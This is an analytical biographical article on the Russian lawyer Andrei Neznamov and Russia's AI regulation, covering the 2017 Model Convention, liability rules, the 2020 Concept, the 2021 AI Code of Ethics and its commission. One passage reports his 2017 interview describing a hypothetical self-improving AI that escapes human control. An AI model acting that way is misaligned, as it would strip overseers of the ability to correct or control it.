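# Andrei Neznamov on Russia's AI Code of Ethics and the regulation of AI

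## From robotics law to Russia's 2020 regulation concept

Andrei Vladimirovich Neznamov is a Russian lawyer who specialises in the regulation of robotics and artificial intelligence (AI). He works for Sberbank (Sber), Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned and a leading AI developer. Sber presented its AI products at a stand for its chatbot GigaChat when Vladimir Putin toured an exhibition in Moscow in December 2024, according to the President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). Neznamov is a member of the AI Ethics Advisory Council, which lists him as director of Sber's Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Center and chairman of the commission that implements Russia's national Code of Ethics in the Field of AI (the Code). He has also sat on the UN's scientific panel on AI since February 2026.

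The Code, adopted in 2021, is soft law, which organisations accept voluntarily and courts do not enforce. It came from the AI Alliance, an industry association whose members in 2021 were Sber, Yandex, VK, MTS, Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund. Neznamov therefore oversees rules produced by an association to which his employer belongs.

Neznamov came to the subject from private practice. In early 2017 he and Viktor Naumov, both then at the international law firm Dentons, started Robopravo ("robot law"), a non-profit research centre. The centre's monthly digest, Robopravo's *Information Bulletin of News and Publications on the Regulation of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), names him as its head and as a candidate of legal sciences, a degree roughly equal to a PhD. Dentons supported the digest and announced a cooperation agreement with Robopravo that September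 (Dentons, 2017). By 2019 he had moved to Sber. *It's Not the Robot's Fault!* (Smith and Neznamov, 2019) lists him as the bank's executive director for AI regulation and a senior research fellow at the Institute of State and Law of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

### The Model Convention of 2017

In November 2017 Neznamov and Naumov released version 1.0 of a Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, a draft international agreement in 42 articles. Neznamov did not write its predecessor, a robotics bill that Dentons drafted in December 2016 for Grishin Robotics, the company of the Mail.ru co-founder Dmitry Grishin. Its drafters, Arkhipov and Naumov, explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Devices in the Context of Law* (2017) that the bill would have amended the Civil Code to create "robot-agents". An owner could have put a robot of a registered model into commerce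 as a limited legal person with its own property and obligations. A Robopravo representative told the business outlet RBC that the bill prompted the Convention, although the two texts hardly overlap.

Articles 1 to 5 of the Convention set its scope. "Robot" covers all robots and any cyber-physical system with AI "in any form" (a cyber-physical system combines software and hardware to act on the physical world). The rules address everyone involved, from researchers and funders to owners, regulators and users.

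Twelve articles on safety follow. Article 6 requires "maximum" safety for "the human being, society and the state", and forbids harm to people, other living beings or their habitat. Article 7 bans the creation of robots "capable of purposefully harming a human on their own initiative", unless the Convention itself provides otherwise. Under Article 9, a process that uses robots must not put people's life or health at greater risk than the same process without robots. Article 13 covers robots whose design and purpose make them capable of killing or seriously injuring: medical robots, implants, highly automated vehicles and military robots. Everyone involved must presume that these robots are dangerous.

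The articles on human control vary in strictness. Under Article 15, people should control robots, directly or indirectly, "to the maximum possible and justified extent", depending on what the robot is for. Article 14 is much stricter, allowing a high-danger robot's potentially negative effect on a person only "under the direct control of another human". Article 13 classes highly automated vehicles as high-danger robots, so a literal reading of Article 14 would leave little room for unsupervised cars. Articles 16 and 17 add two devices that reappear in later Russian policy. Every robot must record its operating conditions and actions in a "black box", and a robot that physically interacts with people outside direct human control must have a "red button" for instant or emergency shutdown.

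The articles on creating robots (18 to 21) mostly require certain attitudes, such as taking social and economic consequences seriously, though Article 20 gives human safety priority over every other design goal. Those on use (22 to 29) cover human rights, predictability, and telling people that they are dealing with a robot. Article 28 makes the robot's creators responsible for compliance, together with "any other person" whose actions can affect it, unless the applicable law or the circumstances indicate otherwise. Article 29 retains an idea from the Grishin bill by allowing robots to act as independent persons in civil commerce, and even own other robots, if national law expressly provides for this.

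Four articles concern AI itself. Developers, researchers and funders must not disregard the view that AI could have irreversible consequences and carry "existential risks" (Article 30). They must also apply a "presumption of danger" and treat any AI technology as dangerous to people until somebody proves otherwise (Article 31). Neznamov and Naumov did not specify who would judge the proof, or by what test. Article 32 requires that a person know about and consent to any interaction with AI, and Article 33 extends the robot rules to cyber-physical systems with AI.

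The Convention devotes four articles to military robots. Their makers must build in unalterable restrictions that match international humanitarian law, wherever the robots will operate. The robots must not "be used to harm the civilian population", and their users must avoid or minimise harm to the lives and health of enemy soldiers by every means possible in the circumstances. Responsibility for war crimes committed with robots follows the rules that apply to crimes by the humans controlling them, and states should work towards treating the use of a robot as an aggravating circumstance. The Convention does not ban autonomous weapons by name, but Articles 7 and 14 come close to a ban if they apply to the battlefield.

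The last five articles explain how the text could spread. Until it became binding, anyone could declare that they voluntarily applied all or part of it, which made it soft law in practice.

The Convention does not use the term "strong AI", the usual name for a hypothetical machine intelligence at or above the human level. Its nearest equivalents are a preamble clause that leaves open the possibility of catastrophe for "the entire human race", the presumption of danger, and Article 8 on "intelligent robots". Under Article 8, such robots must not harm people or allow harm through inaction, unless the harm is forced, justified and prevents something worse. The article adds an exception to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which is a little odd, because the preamble warns the public not to assume that engineers will build Asimov's laws into every system.

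Neznamov discussed strong AI in an interview with the news outlet Realnoe Vremya, *We must not allow to destroy mankind*. He described an AI that brings down a power grid through a malfunction, and then the scenario from Nick Bostrom's writings in which a system improves itself at accelerating speed and escapes control. He argued that even a "0,000001%" chance of such an outcome means that lawyers must intervene. The argument supports intervening in AI, but at odds that small it would also support intervening in many other technologies, and it does not help to choose between rules. He was not a pessimist, though, and in the same interview he called robots "an absolute boon".

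The two lawyers had modest aims. They had collected existing proposals, including the Asilomar AI Principles and a European robotics charter, and turned them into something resembling legal norms, as McNabb of the drone-industry site DRONELIFE reported from a Dentons press release. Neznamov told Realnoe Vremya that they did not expect the UN to accept the text unchanged. The centre sent it to the State Duma (the lower house of parliament), the Foreign Ministry and Russia's representative at the UN. Sergei Zhigarev, who chaired the Duma's economic policy committee and also sat on Robopravo's expert council, confirmed that the committee would consider the text in the first half of 2018.

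The Convention did not become law. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) lists it among several attempts at a general Russian act on AI, mentions the Duma's announced intention to consider it, and describes it as an initiative "conceived to stir up discussion". That matches the aim stated in the Convention's preamble.

### Liability for harm done by robots

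Neznamov's academic writing from these years is mainly about how robots fit into existing law. With Naumov he published a 2017 article on robotics legislation in Russia and abroad and a 2018 article on a strategy for regulating robotics and cyber-physical systems. On his own, he wrote about amending the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic for driverless vehicles. He also edited *New Laws of Robotics*, a 2018 book on robotics regulation around the world. *Regulatory Landscape of Artificial Intelligence* (Neznamov, 2020) sorts the available material into levels, from national strategies and statutes through ethical documents and technical standards to international acts.

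Neznamov made his fullest argument with Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor. It concerns civil liability, one party's legal duty to compensate another for harm. In both Russia and the United States, this duty normally depends on fault, but each system has exceptions in which a blameless party must pay. Sellers are liable for defective products, employers for their employees, and people who engage in abnormally dangerous activities for the harm that results. Smith and Neznamov ask how far these rules apply when a robot hurts someone.

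They first distinguish the manufacturer's conduct from the machine's performance. If a truck swerves into an automated car at the last moment and no car could have avoided the crash, the manufacturer is not liable unless it misrepresented what the car could do. If the car swerves into a truck that it failed to recognise in ordinary conditions the manufacturer should have anticipated, the manufacturer is liable for negligence and defective design. A careless manufacturer whose car performed properly will usually escape liability, though a court might infer that very sloppy software contributed to the crash.

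Liability is hard to decide when a careful manufacturer's car fails. The company may have simulated billions of kilometres and still missed the one angle of sunlight that blinds the system. Smith and Neznamov compare this to a 1944 American case in which a soda bottle exploded because of a crack that the bottler perhaps could not have found. The bottler still had to pay. Courts or legislators could treat robots the same way. They could also expect a "reasonable" manufacturer to do more, such as continuing to supervise and update its products after sale, or decide that it should have foreseen almost anything.

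The two legal systems differ more in how they treat users. Russia's Civil Code lists means of transport among the sources of increased danger, whose operators are liable for harm even without fault. Most American states do not apply that doctrine to ordinary motor vehicles. A Russian user of an automated car could therefore be liable for harm even if they used it with perfect care and the car performed well.

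From this the two authors build a ladder of five levels: intent, recklessness, negligence, unreasonable performance by the system, and any harm at all. A legislator can then choose, for each kind of actor, the level at which liability starts. They offer one cautious version as an illustration:

| Actor | Liability starts at |
|---|---|
| Third party (a passer-by) | Recklessness |
| User | Negligence |
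| Maintainer | Negligence |
| Developer | Unreasonable performance by the system |
| Deployer | Unreasonable performance by the system |
| Insurer | Any harm the system causes |

Suppose a jogger kicks a delivery robot into the path of a cyclist. The jogger pays if the kick was deliberate, but not if it was careless. If dirty sensors caused the crash instead, the maintenance company would pay. If the sensors were clean and working but the robot misread their data, the developer or deployer would pay. The insurer compensates the cyclist in every case. It recovers the money from the jogger only if the kick was deliberate, so the loss from a careless kick would stay with the insurer.

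Smith and Neznamov concede that such categories can harden into arbitrary distinctions. They reply that liability law already differentiates by actor and by danger, and they suggest refining the Russian criteria for dangerous activities as a first step. They disagree on whether a robot could itself be a legal person. Smith rejects the idea because nobody can say where one networked machine ends and the next begins, and because a robot has no money to compensate anyone. Neznamov was "slightly more sympathetic", should the need ever arise. They jointly conclude that the law "will continue to bend rather than break". This is less alarmed than Neznamov was in 2017, but the questions differ, since compensation rules operate after an injury and would be of little use after the kind of catastrophe he had described to Realnoe Vremya.

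### The 2020 Concept

On 19 August 2020 the Russian government issued order 2129-r, which approved a policy document along similar lines, the *Concept for the Development of Regulation of Relations in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Technologies* (2020) (the 2020 Concept). The 2020 Concept set the direction for ministries until the end of 2024 but did not itself change any law. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin presented it as a way to remove barriers in fields "from medicine to space", as quoted in ICT.Moscow's *Concept for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence and robotics until 2024* (2020).

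The government wanted an environment "comfortable" for the safe development of AI, resting on a balance between the interests of individuals, society, the state, developers and consumers. It admitted that ideas about this balance "differ substantially", and for that reason left the most disputed questions open:

- how to protect personal data while letting developers train systems on it
- what exactly AI regulation should cover, and where it should stop
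- when a system must identify itself to the person dealing with it
- which legally significant decisions officials and companies may delegate to a machine
- who answers for harm
- who owns what an AI system produces
- what to do about systems whose decisions nobody can fully explain

Until these questions were answered, the concept favoured developers. Its leading principle was "stimulation as the basis of regulation". Restrictions were reserved for cases with a high risk of harm, and the use of AI alone was not to be a ground for them. The Model Convention had started from the opposite position, treating AI as dangerous until proven otherwise. The government acknowledged that consumers faced unpredictable systems and risks to their privacy, but it considered any additional restrictions on consumer products inadvisable before 2024. It also wanted developers closely involved in drafting the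 rules and encouraged self-regulation through ethical codes, which led to the Code a year later.

The government took much the same position on liability as Smith and Neznamov. It held that the actual state of the technology required no radical change, only gradual work on no-fault liability, insurance and compensation funds.

The order carries only Mishustin's signature, but ICT.Moscow's *Andrey Neznamov has been appointed chairman of the international group* (2020), a notice about his new role in Council of Europe consultations on AI, calls him co-author of both the Concept and Russia's National AI Strategy of 2019. The Concept's wording supports this. Its clause on systems "capable of purposefully harming a human on their own initiative" repeats Article 7 of the Model Convention almost word for word, and the priority it gives human safety over other goals closely follows Article 20. But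 its rules are weaker. The Convention forbade such robots outright, while the government would only restrict them "as a general rule". The red button and the black box were mandatory in 2017, but the Concept only asks officials to look into whether they are necessary. This evidence doesn't show who softened the text, and many people work on a government order.

In ICT.Moscow's *Results of 2020* (2020), Neznamov praised Russia's regulatory concept, saying that almost no other country had one so detailed. He had helped write it, and he was an executive of a company that stood to gain from light rules. In the same interview he was less pleased with the law on data, because the drafters of a bill had dropped anonymisation provisions that business wanted. He had also grown wary of global templates. He said that regulating every use of AI by one general pattern was a "dead-end road" that could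 destroy the industry, though he still thought worldwide rules were "very difficult but necessary".

### Experimental legal regimes

The Concept's main practical instrument was the experimental legal regime, or regulatory sandbox, in which named participants are exempt from certain legal rules for a limited time and in limited places. This lets a company test a product that current law blocks, under state supervision, without the legislature first having to rewrite all the laws involved. If the trial goes well, the legislature can make the temporary rules permanent. A federal law of July 2020 (258-FZ) created the general mechanism for digital innovations, and a companion law of 2021 opened it to uses such as driverless taxis, heavy cargo drones and telemedicine. An exemption can, for example, let participants process anonymised personal data without the consent of the people it came from.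 Neznamov distinguished this sector-based model from the territorial one that Moscow had been trying since July 2020 under a separate law. He wanted as many sandboxes as possible.

Driverless vehicles show why companies asked for legal changes. Russian transport law generally prohibited or severely limited operating a vehicle without a human. In April 2020 the president ordered a package of measures for testing and launching driverless vehicles, due in May. Manufacturers, including Sber, formed an informal consortium and submitted proposals. By December nothing had changed, and the Duma had returned a second draft law for revision. Yandex said it was ready to run cars without a safety driver in a small town but had no legal way to do so.

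The government ended the deadlock with three regimes in 2022, which Neznamov and colleagues describe. A March resolution lets Yandex's testing company run cars at specified locations in Moscow, Innopolis and the Sirius territory with a test driver in one of the front seats. In Innopolis and at the Skolkovo innovation centre, the cars may run empty if a human operator routes and controls them remotely. An October resolution opened the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg, the M-12 and the Central Ring Motorway to driverless trucks for three years, with six companies taking part, including the truck maker KAMAZ and the retailer Magnit. The third regime, from December, covers transport services in certain regions.

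By 2025 Russia had launched 16 experimental regimes, most of them in transport and health. Neznamov and his two co-authors, all of whom work for Sber, add that the authorities had carried out more than half of the Concept's provisions by late 2024, but they do not give the count behind that share. The number of regimes shows how many permissions were granted, but not how safe the vehicles were or whether the trials led to lasting law. In mid-2025 the federal law that would replace the driverless vehicle experiments was still a draft.

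Rules on compensating victims also came late. After an AI conference in November 2021, the president asked for a way to identify those responsible for harm and for a common approach to liability insurance. The resulting amendment, law 169-FZ, dates from July 2024, more than two years after the first driverless regime. It requires participants to insure their civil liability for harm to people's life, health or property and to companies' property. When harm occurs, a commission must examine the circumstances and give an opinion, so that the victim can find out who is responsible. Both duties apply only inside the sandboxes.

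## The 2021 Code of Ethics and the UNESCO Recommendation

The Code began with a request from Vladimir Putin. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) records that he outlined his AI strategy in December 2020 at a conference Sber organised. According to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*, he called that month for a "moral and ethical code" for the field and wanted the profession and business to help write it.

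The AI Alliance drafted the text in 2021 with two state bodies, the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development. TASS lists all three as authors, but the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council* (2021) credits the Alliance with writing the text and the state bodies with supporting the work. The Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, a short guide for prospective signatories, puts the number of experts who discussed the draft at more than 1,000. According to HSE University, which supplied some of the experts, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said at the launch that about 500 had helped develop it. Both figures could be right if the rest only commented on the draft.

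On 26 October 2021 the six members of the Alliance and about a dozen other organisations signed the Code at a forum in Moscow. The others included the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, the telecoms company Rostelecom, the property site Cian and several universities. Sber is first on the Alliance's public list of signatories. A month later Chernyshenko told Kommersant (2021) that 25 organisations had joined and that he expected about 100 by the end of the year. He described the Code as "ethical self-regulation of the market", which understates the state's role. The president had asked for the Code, a ministry had helped to draft it, and the first deputy chief of staff of the Presidential Administration attended the signing.

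### Neznamov's part in the drafting

In September 2021, the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, hosted a round table on the draft, where the AI Alliance identified Neznamov as head of its working group on regulation. This is the clearest evidence that he was one of the association's senior people on the subject while the text could still be changed.

It is less clear whether he wrote any of it. Neither TASS's report nor the AI Alliance's announcement of the signing mentions him. In that announcement, Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, said the bank had "considerably contributed" to the Code but named no individuals. Neznamov's entry in the United Nations' *Panel Members* does not mention drafting.

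Two passages in the Code resemble parts of the Model Convention that Neznamov wrote with Naumov. The Code rules out AI systems "capable of purposefully" harming people, property or the environment, which is similar to Article 7 of the Convention. Its list of AI actors ends with anyone else whose actions could affect a system's results, much like Article 28. This is weak evidence of authorship, though, because the drafters could have taken the first phrase from the 2020 Concept, which the Code cites among its foundations.

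### What the Code contains

The Code has two sections, one on principles and one on how to apply them. It covers the ethical side of designing, testing, deploying and using AI, but only where Russian legislation and technical regulations do not already apply, so each new law on AI narrows its scope. Its recommendations apply only to systems with exclusively civilian uses.

The term "AI actor" covers developers, customers, data suppliers, manufacturers, operators and the experts who measure a system's performance. It also covers people who draft standards and regulations for AI, so Neznamov would probably count as one. Foreigners qualify if their systems operate in Russia or serve people there. AI actors have no obligations under the Code unless they join it.

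The drafters arranged the commitments under six principles:

1. The main priority is to protect the rights and interests of people, including each individual. Actors must respect human autonomy, obey Russian law and guard against discrimination. They should also take account of moral, spiritual and cultural values and the traditions of nations and social groups.
2. Actors must recognise their responsibility when they create or use AI. The attention they give to ethics should match the risk, and they must prevent or limit morally unacceptable consequences that they could reasonably foresee.
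3. Humans always answer for the consequences of using AI.
4. Actors should use AI for its declared purpose and introduce it where it will benefit people. They should also encourage safe and ethical AI, with national priorities in mind.
5. The interests of developing AI stand above those of competition. Developers should compare their systems fairly, warn each other about critical vulnerabilities and make more data available.
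6. Actors should be as open and truthful as possible about what AI can do and the risks it carries.

The fifth principle is partly industrial policy. Under it, actors should help attract Russian private investment and create the conditions for a "national school" of AI development.

The Code words some commitments more strongly than others. Actors "must" comply with the law and "must not" let anyone use AI to harm people, but the Code only recommends assessing a system's risks. For critical systems, it "welcomes" an assessment by a neutral third party in special cases, provided that this does not endanger the developer's trade secrets. HSE University's director of legal research overstated this provision by describing it as a "need for an independent assessment".

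The clause on discrimination is similarly weak, because it only requires actors to make sure that their algorithms and data do not lead to *intentional* discrimination. Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, explained at the October forum that intent is often irrelevant, because a model can pick up a phone number or name that reveals someone's nationality and treat that person differently without the developer noticing the correlation. The Code partly covers this by recommending software that detects discrimination by race, sex, political views, religion, age and other attributes. But it also exempts any rule that treats user groups differently, as long as the actor has declared it.

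The Code recommends that actors inform users "in good faith" that they are interacting with AI when the interaction affects human rights or critical areas of a person's life, and that they let users end the interaction. The Model Convention went further, requiring knowledge and consent for any interaction with AI. Neznamov pointed out in Kommersant that California already had a mandatory rule on identifying chatbots.

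The Code's wording on human responsibility is firmer. Actors must not hand over "responsible moral choice" to an AI system or make it answerable for decisions. A human must answer for everything the system does, but the Code defines "human" here as any natural or legal person that Russian law can hold liable, which includes companies. Actors should also supervise their systems, for instance by logging their operation. People should be able to prevent or cancel socially and legally significant decisions where this is "reasonably applicable".

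The clause headed "Control of recursive self-improvement" is named after the runaway process that Neznamov had described to Realnoe Vremya, but its two sentences are about universal or "strong" AI. The first recommends that actors cooperate in identifying and verifying information about ways of creating such AI, and in preventing any threats from it. The second places the *use* of strong AI under state control. The clause does not extend state control to development, set a threshold at which a system becomes "strong", or specify which authority would exercise control. At the October forum, estimates of when such systems would arrive ranged from seven years to several decades. Alexander Osadchuk, then acting head of the Defence Ministry's research directorate, wanted "guaranteed control" over their development, which goes further than the Code.

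The Code's second section explains how to join. An organisation applies to a commission, which keeps a public register of members. The AI Alliance runs the commission's secretariat. The new member appoints an ethics officer, preferably on joining or within two months, and may set up an internal ethics commission. Members may also build a shared collection of best and worst practices and certify their systems voluntarily. The Code recommends writing checklists and methods for applying it, so signatories joined before they knew in detail how to comply.

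### An example: a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank signs the Code and runs a chatbot that answers questions about accounts and processes loan applications. Before launch, the bank should assess the risks and check the chatbot's data and algorithms for intentional discrimination. It must also protect customers' personal data, as the law already requires.

When a customer asks about opening hours, the bank can reasonably not disclose that a chatbot is answering. A loan application probably touches a "critical area" of the customer's life, so the bank should tell the customer they are talking to a machine and let them end the conversation. The Code doesn't define critical areas, so the bank decides what counts as one. It also doesn't have to offer a human employee instead. If the chatbot refuses the loan, an employee should be able to reverse the refusal where that is reasonable, and the bank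 cannot blame the software for a bad decision.

Now suppose the bank lets loan applicants believe they are talking to a person. The Code sets no fines and has no complaints procedure for customers and no rule for removing a member from the register. An applicant who found out could write to the ethics officer, whom the bank appointed. The only material incentive to comply is a provision that others "may" consider membership and compliance when they grant support to an AI actor or do business with one. If the chatbot also leaked personal data, the authorities could act under data protection law, as they could against a bank that had never signed the Code.

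At Sber, such a chatbot would also fall under the bank's own five principles, which are mandatory throughout the group. EWDN's *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles* lists them as secure, explainable, reliable, responsible and fair AI. They have no specific clause on disclosing a chatbot's identity either.

### Why a voluntary code?

Neznamov gave only brief reasons in public for the voluntary approach. At the Federation Council he said that ethical recommendations "can be very important for the development of AI technologies". In Kommersant that November he praised the Code as pragmatic and focused on specific cases. Pankova (2023), in *Conference Results on “National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation”*, summarises a speech in which he said ethics had become "almost the dominant way of regulating technology" in Russia and a "common language" for discussing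 it. He described a flexible system in which statutes set the basic rules and leave many decisions to ethics. These remarks describe the approach more than they defend it. He came closer to defending it in 2020, when he warned that a single template for all AI could destroy the industry.

In his interview with Kommersant, Chernyshenko presented soft regulation as a more flexible alternative to strict state control, one that can respond quickly in fields such as medicine and driverless transport. He said it reduces the risk of mistakes where the state cannot yet introduce strict rules, and added that ethics supplements law and technical standards but cannot replace them. He also said the government was not talking about compulsion, at least until it saw direct risks of ethical violations.

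Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues (2021), in *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, make a more general version of the argument. When a new technology spreads quickly, existing rules are inadequate, but a legislature that hurries may hold back science it doesn't yet understand. In the meantime, soft law lets those involved agree on non-binding rules, as broad or narrow as they like.

The companies also had commercial reasons. Krainov said the Code let them tell society "we are good", and he called users' trust the most valuable capital a business has. Andrzej Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft described signing as an advertising campaign "in the good sense" and warned that coercion would "kill everything good" in the project. Ruslan Ibragimov of the telecoms company MTS argued that the Code's rules could acquire legal force without a new statute if enough companies follow them, because Russian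 law recognises established business custom as a source of law. That would require evidence that signatories follow the Code, which a list of members does not provide.

Another idea in these discussions was that AI ethics concerns people rather than machines. The AI Alliance states in its guide that the Code "does not define the ethics of AI" but helps to organise relations between people and companies. At the forum, Igor Pivovarov, an analyst at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, argued that because current AI has no inner self and makes no choices, only the ethics of developers and users makes sense to discuss. This view fits the Code's emphasis on human responsibility, but it has no bearing on whether the rules should be voluntary, because binding laws also apply to people.

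Some participants wanted more than a voluntary code. Senator Irina Rukavishnikova, first deputy chair of the Federation Council's committee on constitutional legislation, said at the September round table that the Code's "mere existence" did not settle the problem. She wanted its principles to develop into legal norms and enforcement practice. Olga Minaeva of the software company ABBYY proposed mandatory requirements in sensitive fields such as medicine. The state could, for example, direct its own companies to work only with developers who had adopted the Code and were following it. Chernyshenko's plan did not go that far. He said the government would recommend that public bodies and state companies bring all their AI projects into line with ethical principles.

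Christian Bartholin, the chair of the Council of Europe's committee on AI, gave the forum its sharpest warning, saying that the social consequences could be "extremely destructive" without a system of responsibility. His committee was preparing to work on binding rules, and he argued that no country could regulate a global technology alone. In July 2021 the committee had published a survey of 260 experts from different countries. Most of them wanted stricter state regulation and thought that existing recommendations were not enough to solve practical problems.

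Others doubted that companies could apply such general principles consistently. Sergei Izrailit of the Skolkovo Foundation said that interpreting the Code takes a lot of common sense, and called for more specific provisions. Alexander Tormasov, the rector of Innopolis University, wanted a series of tests to support every claim that a technology is ethical. A loan algorithm, for instance, should give acceptable results regardless of the applicant's sex or nationality. He also thought that different people should write the tests, run them, update them and check the results.

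The Code does not separate these roles. Large AI developers helped write it, were its first signatories, and fund the association that runs its secretariat. Each signatory also chooses its own ethics officer. The argument for this arrangement is that developers understand the technology and are more likely to follow rules they have accepted. That is plausible for inexpensive commitments but less convincing for costly ones, because a voluntary code gives companies no reason to comply beyond reputation and possible state support.

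Another gap is that the Code excludes military uses and so, unlike the Model Convention, has no rules on military robots. Osadchuk's call for guaranteed control over strong AI therefore came from a ministry whose own weapons the Code does not cover. Neznamov and the Alliance could reply that an industry association has no authority over the armed forces, but that limit did not apply to the state bodies that helped draft the Code.

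### The UNESCO Recommendation

On 23 November 2021, four weeks after the signing in Moscow, the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation is a non-binding guide for UNESCO's 193 member states. It covers human rights, safety, privacy and human oversight, and applies these to policy areas such as health, education, culture and the labour market.

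Twenty-four independent experts wrote the first draft of the Recommendation in 2020. Government-nominated experts then revised it in April and June 2021, with further consultations in between. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) shows that Russia mostly tried to limit what the text would demand of states. It persuaded the others to add "on a voluntary basis" to the preamble. It failed to add a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data, and it and Iran failed to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights". Russia also objected that the section on monitoring put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it considered outside UNESCO's remit. It asked for more on minority languages than the others would accept, because it worried that without an explicit mention their speakers might lose access to education in AI ethics.

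The sources do not show whether Neznamov took part in these negotiations. UNESCO's report identifies speakers by country and does not name Russia's experts. In December 2020 he told ICT.Moscow that UNESCO's work on the draft was among the most noticeable international efforts of the year. His official UN biography does not mention UNESCO. In the 2023 speech that Pankova summarises, he said that Russia and China had "clearly indicated" in 2021 that they had their own national frameworks for AI ethics, but he did not describe a role of his own. His documented international post from this period was at the Council of Europe, which is separate from UNESCO.

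At the same 2023 conference, Svetlana Zakharova of the Russian presidential office called the Code "an important contribution to the UNESCO Recommendation". The dates make this doubtful. The government experts had approved most of the Recommendation's paragraphs by the end of June 2021, while the Alliance was still holding some of its first public discussions of the Code in September. The Recommendation more likely influenced the Code, and the Alliance's guide states that its authors took global trends into account.

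Neznamov wrote in Kommersant that the Code already reflected all the main principles of the Recommendation, so Russia would not need any additional documents. The comparison is fair at the level of broad principles, since both texts call for respect for human rights, non-discrimination, data protection and human responsibility. The Recommendation also opposes giving AI systems legal personality, and the Code's rule that a person or company must always answer for them is consistent with this.

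The claim does not hold for surveillance. Under the Recommendation, states should not use AI for "social scoring and mass surveillance purposes", as quoted in Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and treating them accordingly. The Code mentions neither practice. Its clauses on privacy and discrimination might restrain a company that wanted to rate its customers, but they would not clearly forbid such ratings, and they defer to Russian law on personal data. The omission matters because Chernyshenko named public security among the fields where he expected AI to spread fastest. The Recommendation's effect is also uncertain, since Inter Press Service noted that some of the states that adopted it are known to use AI for such surveillance.

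The documents also differ in how they follow up on compliance. Neznamov argued that the Code had the wider range of implementation mechanisms, and it does provide for ethics officers, a commission and a public register, all at the level of individual organisations. Under the Recommendation, he explained, governments would have to report on their progress, and UNESCO planned a method for assessing how well each country was doing. According to Abramova and colleagues, experts complained during the drafting that this method was unclear and not transparent. Even so, an outside body would examine what governments had done, whereas the Code does not require anyone independent of the signatories to check whether they keep their commitments.

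## Applying the Code and responding to generative AI, 2022 to 2025

In 2022 the AI Alliance set up the commission that the Code had provided for. An early version of the Alliance's website lists ten members. They included Neznamov, Krainov of Yandex, and both Izrailit and Tormasov, who had called for more specific provisions and independent tests when the Code was launched. By April 2026 the commission had 23 members, one of them from the government's Analytical Center, and Neznamov chaired it.

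### What the commission can do

Commission members serve two-year terms and may stand for re-election any number of times. The commission approves applications to join the Code, creates working groups, issues recommendations and proposes ideas for regulation. It may also ask signatories for information, which is the closest it comes to an investigative power. It cannot fine companies or order them to change their products.

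Anyone can write to the commission about an unethical use of AI, and the AI Alliance promises a reply. The loan applicant misled by a bank's chatbot could therefore complain to somebody outside the bank. The commission also publishes answers to the most important and frequent questions, such as whether people should always know that they are dealing with AI. These answers are general advice, not rulings on complaints about particular companies.

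Seven working groups do the detailed work. Four cover medicine, education, justice and journalism. One develops methods for assessing risk, and another collects examples of good practice. The seventh, under the analyst Andrei Kuleshov, is supposed to draw up criteria for compliance with the Code and assess signatories against them. Neznamov, a manager at Sber, is one of its six members, and Sber is among the signatories the group is meant to assess.

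There is little public record of such judgements. The news list on the commission's website runs from 2021 to 2026 and covers signing ceremonies, recommendations and two award galas, but it includes no rulings on or assessments of named signatories. The commission may have settled some matters privately, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever found a breach.

Each signatory has an ethics officer who is responsible for applying the Code in the organisation and whom the employer can nominate to the commission. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) calls these officers a distinctive feature of the Russian model. An officer may catch a problem that no outsider would hear about, but criticising a profitable product means criticising the employer who pays their salary.

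The newest body is the AI Ethics Advisory Council. Of the 30 people listed as members, five are clergy: three Orthodox priests, a rabbi and a mufti. Two more represent the Russian Orthodox Church. The other 23 are Neznamov, 21 of his fellow commission members and the commission's executive secretary, Sofia Fokina, who also works at Sber. The council therefore brings religious opinion into the commission's work but does not act as a separate check on the commission. It takes questions from the public about the moral side of technology and can give advice, but it has no stated authority over signatories.

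Archpriest Alexander Abramov, secretary of the Church's commission on bioethics, said the Church and Sber had created the council jointly. According to the Orthodox outlet Radonezh, he said this when he met Sberbank's Vedyakhin at the bank's AI conference in November 2026.

### What the signatory counts measure

About 30 organisations had joined the Code by the end of 2021, far fewer than the 100 that Chernyshenko had expected. Membership reached 226 by September 2023, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2023), with members from 27 Russian regions and 17 jurisdictions. It passed 400 in 2024, then roughly doubled to more than 820 later that year when 423 organisations joined at a single technology congress. Global Digital Forum reported over 900 members in 2025, including more than 50 international companies, and the commission's website showed 1,294 by April 2026.

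These figures show that the Alliance is good at recruiting. They count approved applications, so a university, a ministry and a large AI developer each count as one. They do not show how much of Russia's AI industry the Code covers, how many members have appointed an ethics officer, or whether anyone has changed a product because of the Code. The mass signing in 2024 makes the last question more pressing, because it is hard to believe that all 423 organisations had reviewed their systems before signing.

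### The declaration on generative AI

ChatGPT appeared about a year after the Code, and generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, soon raised questions that the Code had not covered in detail. ITMO University traces the Alliance's declaration on generative AI to a series of presidential orders issued after a conference in November 2023. The Code had also followed prompting from the president.

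Companies and universities adopted AI Alliance Russia's *Declaration on responsible use of generative AI* in Moscow on 13 March 2024. Its ten signatories include Sber, Yandex, MTS AI (the AI company of the telecoms group MTS), HSE University, Skoltech, Innopolis University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, ITMO and a software institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The declaration has far fewer signatories than the Code, but they include some of the country's main developers of generative models.

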